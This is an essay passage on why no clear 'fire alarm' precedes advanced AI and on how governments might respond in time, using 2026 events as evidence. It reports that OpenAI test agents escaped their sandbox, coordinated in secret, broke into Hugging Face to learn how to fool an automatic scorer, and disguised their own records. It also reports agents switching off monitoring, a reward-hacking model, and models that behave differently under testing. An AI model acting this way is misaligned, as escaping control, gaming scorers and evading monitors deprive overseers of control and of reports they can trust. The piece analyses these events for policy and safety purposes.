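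In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that no sign short of a working AGI would persuade everyone that it was close. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time. At that rate, at least one student would react in 98% of groups of three if each acted independently, but nobody reacted in five of the eight groups tested. Students placed with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people try to look calm while they check whether others are worried, so everyone sees calm faces.

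A fire alarm gets people to leave a building even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expected signs that AGI was coming, but none that would work like a fire alarm, because people could always dispute what a given sign meant.

One of his reasons was that even inventors misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Progress depends on whoever knows most, but other experts know less and judge how far off it is by how hard the problem looks to them.

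Impressive feats are also ambiguous evidence of progress toward general intelligence. When Deep Blue beat the world champion, people mostly learned that a computer could play chess without much general intelligence. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

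He concluded that waiting for a clear sign was reckless. Under what he called the "law of continued failure", authorities that mishandle a large, obvious problem will probably mishandle the next warning too. If a general panic did come, he expected it to be set off by a coincidence, such as a Hollywood film, and to be about relatively trivial dangers.

A reader objected that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to, so society could pick a somewhat arbitrary milestone and practise responding to it. A more basic objection is that Yudkowsky was writing about signs of how near AGI is, while people can recognise a danger without agreeing on a date. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* distinguishes signs of danger from signs that AGI is near. It calls an AI's attempt to break out of a laboratory a "warning shot". A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be a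 fire alarm only if people widely agreed that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. AI reached gold-medal standard in 2025, having already mastered chess and Go, but people still did not widely agree on this. Yudkowsky has so far been right that there would be no fire alarm, but there was a serious warning shot in 2026.

### The July break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The dates below come from *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) and *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026).

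| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the main attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Main attack begins | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 8 |
| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert | 11 |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility | 13 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | 49 |
| 30 September | California serves OpenAI with a subpoena | 84 |
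| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 131 |

OpenAI was slow to find out what its agents had done. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. The news got out quickly, as Hibbard would have expected, but it came from the victim rather than a whistle-blower. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, no outside company would have had anything to disclose. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

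People took longer to learn how serious the break-in was. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, work at its offices for six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, who was one of the three, listed five things she had got badly wrong beforehand. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating, and 700 of them joined the attack, whereas she had assumed that a few agents escaped separately and went looking for the answers to their test. The agents could already produce the answers and were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some also disguised their actions in their own records.

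Even Cotra, a specialist, got far too mild a picture from OpenAI's first announcement. OpenAI revealed more at a security conference on 5 August, and the full reports came three weeks later. That seven-week delay would matter little in a three-year takeoff but would use up more than half of a three-month one.

Cotra felt that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating that researchers had known about six months earlier to an AI takeover. She also thought it might be the last clear warning. These agents were trying to deceive a scoring program and made little effort to hide from people, but later agents might try to hide, and companies might cover up what they found. She expected that within about six months, leading AI agents would be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company.

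One reader of her post suggested a milder explanation, that the agents were just trying very hard to finish a task and hiding information had become a useful way to do it. That does not make the danger smaller, because an AI that deceives people to finish a task has still deceived them. Another reader asked why OpenAI had not used machines with no internet connection. That would help only with testing, since a useful agent often needs access to other systems. But both comments show that informed people can look at the same incident and disagree about what it means, as Yudkowsky predicted.

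California's lawsuit rests on existing laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it operates and give up any profits from the practices. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards. Although California didn't need a new law, it took more than four months after the attack to file the suit.

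### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all" before the decade is over. Two days later, Forlini (2026) reported that the post had over 150 million views.

Better-known people had given similar warnings to much smaller audiences. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares the post with one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million views in 48 hours. Geoffrey Hinton, later a Nobel laureate, had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately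 pacing" AI development.

Muehlhauser had expected alarm to follow the public statements of prestigious scientists, but Coxon drew a large audience despite being far less prominent than Hinton. Lichtenberg suggests that the public was more willing to listen because many people had turned against data centres. By September, polls found that at least 71% of Americans opposed having one nearby and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. Lichtenberg adds that repetition alone can make even a false claim seem plausible. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no evidence that he was right.

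Yudkowsky was partly right about how a panic would start. Electricity bills contributed to this one, but an AI researcher set it off by discussing human extinction two months after a real break-in.

The post also worked partly as a fire alarm. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon as writing that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. They were behaving much like the students in the smoky room. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then agreed with him in public and put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development. The heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown,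 according to Hiscott and Hendrycks' *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (2026).

Forlini complained that Coxon's post had not told people what they were supposed to do. Unlike people who hear a fire alarm and leave the building, people who fear superintelligence have no agreed next step.

Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Hibbard was right that insiders would speak out, but having to give up equity will keep some of them quiet.

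### What the public expects

Most Americans expect slower AI progress than the people building it do. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues put largely the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees (*The AI expectations gap*, 2026). The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while only 5% of US workers thought this about their own jobs.

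If the staff are right, most people understand what AI can do now but will still be surprised, because they underestimate how fast it is changing. The staff could be wrong, though. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to join an AI company, and many own shares in it. They also report saving more time with AI. Among those who use it at work, 59% of the staff said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the public. The public is not complacent either, since two in five adults expect a Nobel-level discovery within about four years.

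People may also worry more about other effects of AI. In late 2025 Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans and found that job loss was the most common fear in every state, at 64%, followed by dependence on AI for thinking, at 56%. The events of 2026 may have changed that order. A legislature that responded to these fears might pass a law on retraining workers, which would do nothing about agents that escape from a laboratory.

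### What outsiders cannot see

Companies usually test their strongest models before releasing them, and they never release some of them. An internal research prototype led the attack on Hugging Face, so nobody outside OpenAI could have studied it beforehand. If people judged the danger only by released models, and companies released each model six months after it started working internally, the window in the hypothetical three-year takeoff would shrink from eighteen months to twelve. An emergency law that took a year would then come into force just as the window closed.

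Outside investigators can narrow this gap, but only as far as the company lets them. METR's team studied only the events of 7 to 13 July. METR now wants investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR and Redwood Research published the team's findings themselves. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the report.

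Anthropic, by contrast, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. With only two cases, the difference in openness may reflect the companies rather than the kind of information. But companies have a good commercial reason to be more open about a past accident than about their rate of progress, because rivals could learn from knowing that rate. The rate of progress is also what outsiders most need to know to judge how much time is left.

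More testing may not help if the tests measure the wrong thing. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) describes a study of a model called Hacker-Opus, which had learned to pursue reward by cheating. Standard automated audits gave it scores similar to those of the model the researchers had started from. Anthropic's routine training monitors did far better, flagging as significant or severe 97% of the training tasks where the model cheated at least 1% of the time. The model was easy to catch because it stated in its written reasoning that it was cheating. Further training reduced the measured misbehaviour to zero, but the researchers could not establish that the reward-seeking itself had gone.

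A model that recognises a test may also behave differently during it. Coxon told Axios that models know when someone is testing them, and called this "just a daily fact" of working with them. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, as Bonta noted in his lawsuit. If agents did this during a takeoff, the company might know as little about what was happening as everyone else.

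### Hibbard's forecast after 2026

By late 2026, the frightened voters and excited politicians that Hibbard expected had appeared. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. According to headlines in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, six AI companies signed an accord with the White House in October, and the November midterms favoured candidates who backed AI regulation. The Center also reported that the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI.

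These measures fall well short of the "aggressive safety regulation" he thought necessary. Under his plan, developers would have to convince inspectors that a design was safe before they built it. In the California lawsuit, the state has to show that a company did wrong after the damage has already happened. An accord covers only the companies that sign it, and a dialogue is at best a first step toward a treaty.

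Hibbard could reply that three months is too soon to judge. If the general alarm began in September 2026, and a country needs one to two years after that to pass and enforce a law restricting AI companies, the law would be in force between September 2027 and September 2028. But he also assumed that voters would fear the AI itself, and so far they have been most effective at opposing data centres. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict new data centres. Such limits might slow AI by making computing power scarcer, but they don't give anyone the power to inspect a model.

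## Whether the response can be prepared in advance

A society that waits for the general alarm can respond only during the window for action. The 2003 argument assumes that every society will wait, which sets the head start H to zero in W + H < R. People could instead act before the alarm, or agree beforehand on what will set off a response, so that they have less left to do when the alarm comes. They could also try to slow AI down or help governments work faster.

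### Acting before the alarm

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, March 2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in detail for starting preparations early. They ask readers to imagine that all the discoveries and inventions made between 1925 and 2025 had arrived within ten years. In this scenario, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People do not think any faster, so it is as if events kept their real timetable but people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

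MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI that can replace human researchers will probably cause progress at about this speed. In their model, a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to rise at least 600-fold, and they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing once AI matches human researchers, and AI's research effort still rises about ten-million-fold over the next decade. This far exceeds even the higher requirement, but the extra effort helps only where thinking can replace experiments. If a drug needs a two-year trial, adding AI researchers can't produce the result in a month. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven, and slower in drug development than in mathematics.

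Ten years is long enough to pass most laws, but a lot would change while legislators worked on each one. The EU took five years and three months to make its rules for general-purpose AI enforceable. At ten times the usual pace, more than fifty years of technological progress would happen in that time, which is like proposing rules for computers in 1974 and starting to enforce them in 2026.

Some of these problems may need work before superintelligence exists. A group might use AI to seize control of a country before anyone had a superintelligence to ask for help, and might then own the superintelligence. Treaties also take years to negotiate, and officials take years to learn a subject. Some people would still leave most of the problems to superintelligence, because they think it can solve them if it does what people want, and that nothing else will matter if it doesn't. MacAskill and Moorhouse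 agree that some work can wait. They see limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology, for example, because it will probably arrive late, when AI can help.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's most interesting example is a deal that rivals can make only while they don't know which of them will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it, so both could promise now to share the benefits of superintelligence and respect each other's sovereignty. Once one of them has superintelligence, it would gain nothing by making such a promise. It would also gain nothing by keeping one it had already made, and they concede that it would be very hard to make the promise credible.

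AI researchers have a similar deadline. They could collectively refuse to work for companies that cross agreed lines, but they will lose most of that power once AI can do their jobs.

### Rules written too soon

In 2003, both sides saw a problem with early regulation. Hibbard thought it would be counter-productive until machines showed real intelligence, and Yudkowsky expected legislators to ban the features that let an AI correct its own mistakes. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), the American law professor McGinnis also objected that government did not know enough to set clear requirements for a friendly AI project, or even to define a finished friendly AI.

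AI companies still have this problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, says the company cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model is dangerous or which precautions will be enough. Anthropic therefore recommends that developers make a strong argument for the safety of their systems and that outside bodies judge it. This avoids writing the wrong test into law, but Anthropic acknowledges that people may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

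The objection is strong against detailed technical rules. SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations missed most of the Claude models released in the law's first year, and Hibbard's limit of 10¹⁵ would have aged much worse. The objection is weaker against giving an agency the power to inspect laboratories, hiring its staff and requiring companies to report accidents, because none of these depends much on how the AI works.

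Passing a flawed law early may also save time, because it can be amended later. The EU amended the AI Act far faster than it had passed it. That amendment postponed rules, which is easier than tightening them, so the comparison overstates the case for starting early. But if an emergency amendment took a year and a new law took three, having the flawed law would still save two years. The exception is a law that makes AI more dangerous, as Yudkowsky thought Hibbard's would, because companies might obey it for years before anyone noticed the danger.

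### Agreeing on a trigger

A trigger is a commitment of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y". People agree on Y while they are calm, and later they only have to establish that a model can do X. Of the four parts of response time, agreement, and perhaps enactment, then happens before the alarm.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest declaring that the intelligence explosion has begun once AI has automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. They worry that if each advance is modest, people will never agree that something serious is happening. But the threshold is only useful if people can tell when AI has crossed it. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to a Chinese news report, 龙's *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力*. People could disagree about whether this passed the halfway mark, since most of a researcher's work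 is arguably not writing code.

Anthropic has tried harder than most to define a trigger of this kind. Its threshold for automated AI research has two alternative conditions. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which requires all of the following:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the old rate. It compares the new rate both with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research and with the fastest progress it has seen under those conditions over at least three generations of models.
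- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithms together normally give a ninefold gain each year, the doubled rate gives an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on its observations of current ones. Zinner (2026) compared the three versions of the filing in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already occurred.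 Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom.

Letting expectations count was sensible, because test scores show how fast research was going some months ago. Even so, the trigger may have gone off late. Zinner reports that METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. If it had, the delay was nearly four months, more than a fifth of an eighteen-month window. Expectations are also harder for outsiders to check than results. METR could not publish Anthropic's forecasts for its future models, for example.

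#### What follows from it

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The company plans to fund ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical AI development, and have AI search the logs for threats from employees and AI systems. It will also test its models' behaviour more systematically and publish reports, which at least one outside expert will review. In the November filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications.

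It recommends much more for the industry as a whole. Developers past this point should be able to argue convincingly that neither a team backed by a leading state nor their own chief executive could use their models to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations unless others do the same.

An earlier, stricter version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research group on AI governance. Anthropic replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026, less than nine months before it announced that it had met the new threshold. One executive explained the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according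 to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It still says it would strongly consider pausing to make its models safer.

The change shows the main weakness of a voluntary trigger: the company can rewrite it as the time to apply it approaches. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new version, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. That is a fair defence of the company's honesty, but it also means the old commitment was never as binding as many people had thought.

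#### Who can enforce it

Enforcement is almost entirely internal. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on risks that other developers would create anyway. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

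Staff can report violations of this policy anonymously, and a third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures, though not whether its decisions were good. Securities law gives the company a strong reason not to mislead investors about the threshold, but no reason to slow down after crossing it. Anthropic addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate documents, so breaking the policy would not necessarily break the law.

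A government could fix much of this by setting one trigger for every developer, since no developer would then fall behind a rival by obeying it. Voluntary policies could serve as a first draft, and GovAI notes that policies like Anthropic's have already served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. A legislature would still have to choose a consequence that matters, and the companies most affected would still hold most of the evidence about whether the trigger had been met.

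### Slowing the takeoff

Slowing AI lengthens the window for action, and a modest slowdown might be enough. In the hypothetical three-year takeoff, the window was eighteen months, and a law that took as long as New York's RAISE Act came four months late. If every stage of that takeoff took a quarter longer, the window would be twenty-two and a half months and the law would arrive just in time. Rules that took as long as the EU's would arrive in time only if the takeoff lasted three and a half times as long.

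Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, warns that fully autonomous self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. The company proposed that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI so that "societal structures and alignment research" could keep up (quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* describes this as asking the industry to agree on a brake before it needs one.

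Like any other response, a pause takes time, because governments must recognize the danger, agree on what to do and enforce the agreement. If they start negotiating only after the alarm, the talks will use up the time they are meant to extend. The negotiators of the 1963 test ban finished quickly only because their governments had started discussing it years before.

#### Checking that everyone has slowed down

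Anthropic acknowledged that verification is difficult. According to the June article, as quoted by 龙, training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and use equipment with many other uses. The temptation to cheat is also very strong, because whoever continues while others pause may gain the lead.

McGinnis had made a similar argument in 2010. Building a nuclear bomb takes a large industrial base and there are few ways to do it, whereas he thought people could do AI research in a garage and succeed by many routes. The point about the garage is less convincing now, because the data centres behind today's leading models are hard to hide. But it is still difficult to tell what the chips inside are doing, because the same chips can answer customers' questions or train a new model.

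Limits on computing power therefore look more practical than they did in 2010, as does Hibbard's idea of starting with the chip factories. But a fixed limit would soon become less effective. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as Anson Ho and colleagues estimated, after three years developers can train an equally capable model with 1/216 of the computing power. Regulators would have to keep tightening the limit unless it also slowed the search for better algorithms. They would also have to cover experiments, not just single large training runs, since Anthropic reached the frontier with runs below 10²⁶ operations.

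Inspectors inside the companies could observe things that satellites and electricity meters cannot detect. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. These measures would help among companies that have agreed to slow down, but would do little about a secret project in a country that has not.

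#### Who should slow down first

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was among the AI company employees who signed July's appeal to the US government to help pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reports that critics accused the signatories of being naive about China, trying to shape regulation to suit themselves, and asking the government to stop work that the industry could in theory stop by itself.

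The last complaint is somewhat persuasive. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's investor filing as showing that the company will accept outside evaluators but will not slow down alone. In his reading, its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this. A company can consistently want everyone to stop while refusing to stop first, and anyone who believes there is a race would do the same. But investors have now put a great deal of money into the process that the company wants the option to pause.

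The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be better to start with American regulation than with an international agreement. Many people assume that the agreement must come first, as the project itself did in its scenario *AI 2040*. One reason to start with regulation is that slower progress in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. American officials think that Chinese developers have gained a lot from copying the outputs of American models. But copying mainly helps a developer that is behind, so the slowdown in China would shrink as the gap closed. American regulation alone might gain the months that separate the two countries, and after that an agreement would be necessary.

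#### Arguments against slowing down

*Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (Internet Governance Project, 2026) objected that people had called for a pause three years earlier and none of the disasters they predicted had followed. It noted that humans were still around and American unemployment was only 4.3%. This is good evidence against anyone who expected catastrophe by 2026. It is much weaker evidence against a takeoff, because Yudkowsky and Christiano, who disagreed about most other things, both allowed that AI might become very capable before it caused a catastrophe. The article also appeared a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

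McGinnis argued that if the United States gave up advanced AI, it would hand an advantage to worse governments. His argument is strongest against giving up AI permanently and alone. A country that is a year ahead can slow down for some months and still be ahead, so how long it can safely pause depends on the size of its lead and how well it can measure that lead.

Others suspect self-interest. 龙 reports that critics saw the June proposal as an attempt to use fear of AI to restrict competitors, especially those that release their models openly. A stock analyst said Anthropic was really asking to be allowed to stay in the lead, and predicted that such statements would encourage every country to invest in AI. The suspicion is reasonable, since a pause would preserve the companies' current ranking. But whether a pause would be good for everyone else doesn't depend on the leader's motives, and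 inspectors could apply the same limits to Anthropic.

A slowdown could also make the later takeoff faster if chips kept improving in the meantime, as Yudkowsky warned in 2001. MacAskill and Moorhouse use similar reasoning to suggest that starting the intelligence explosion earlier could spread it out, because developers would use up some of the possible software improvements now and have less room for a sudden jump later. They also favour slowing the period of fastest change. Starting earlier is hard to recommend to a government in late 2026, because AI is already speeding up AI research, nobody knows how much room for improvement is left, and institutions would have less time to prepare.

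### Speeding up governments

McGinnis thought governments should have more AI because it can gather and analyse the information that officials need, including information about AI. He argued that most new technologies, such as biotechnology, create problems for regulators without helping to solve them. He pointed out that a chemist suggested in the 1890s that people could warm the climate, yet a scientist who repeated the idea in the 1930s seemed eccentric. Better analysis, he thought, might have acted as "a fire alarm" much earlier. He wanted the government to fund friendly AI through panels of expert reviewers, as it funds medical research, beginning with a small and cheap programme.

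AI would shorten some parts of a response more than others. It can read incident reports and search company logs in minutes, and draft a bill in an afternoon, but it cannot make two parties agree on the bill, and courts and elections would still run on their own schedules. The figures below are invented and give times in months for a law that would otherwise take three years.

| Part of the response | Without AI | With AI |
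|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 6 | 2 |
| Agreement | 12 | 12 |
| Enactment | 6 | 5 |
| Enforcement | 12 | 5 |
| Total | 36 | 24 |

With an eighteen-month window, the law comes six months late instead of eighteen. A six-month head start or a takeoff that lasted a third longer would eliminate the delay. Half of the time still needed is spent reaching agreement, the step where AI helps least in this example. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about this step. They imagine AI negotiators that could examine both sides' secrets, propose a deal and then erase what they had seen. But two rival governments would first have to trust the same negotiator.

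AI would probably help soonest with enforcement. AI assistants could let a small team of inspectors, like the EU's, examine far more evidence. Few governments were ready for this when MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote. Civil servants doing sensitive work in the United States and Britain could not easily use the best publicly available models. Governments can change purchasing rules, arrange secure access and train staff now, all of which takes much longer in an emergency. MacAskill and Moorhouse think getting such help even a few months earlier could be enormously useful during a takeoff.

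The obvious danger is that officials would rely on the systems they are supposed to control. McGinnis recognised this to some extent, since he expected AI to help regulators only as long as it "remains beneficent". Anthropic goes further in its policy, warning that once AI has automated research, it may also produce much of the evidence about its own safety and be good at deceiving people, so reviewers should consider the possibility that AI has tampered with that evidence. OpenAI's agents have already switched off monitoring inside the company.

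An honest AI could mislead officials too. A company might train its model to judge the company leniently, and politicians might choose AI advisers that agree with them, as many already do with human advisers. A government could reduce these risks by using one company's model to check another's, or by keeping an older and weaker model for the most sensitive work. Neither method is safe if the models share faults. If officials had to shut down the most capable AI in an emergency, they might also lose their best means of inspection.
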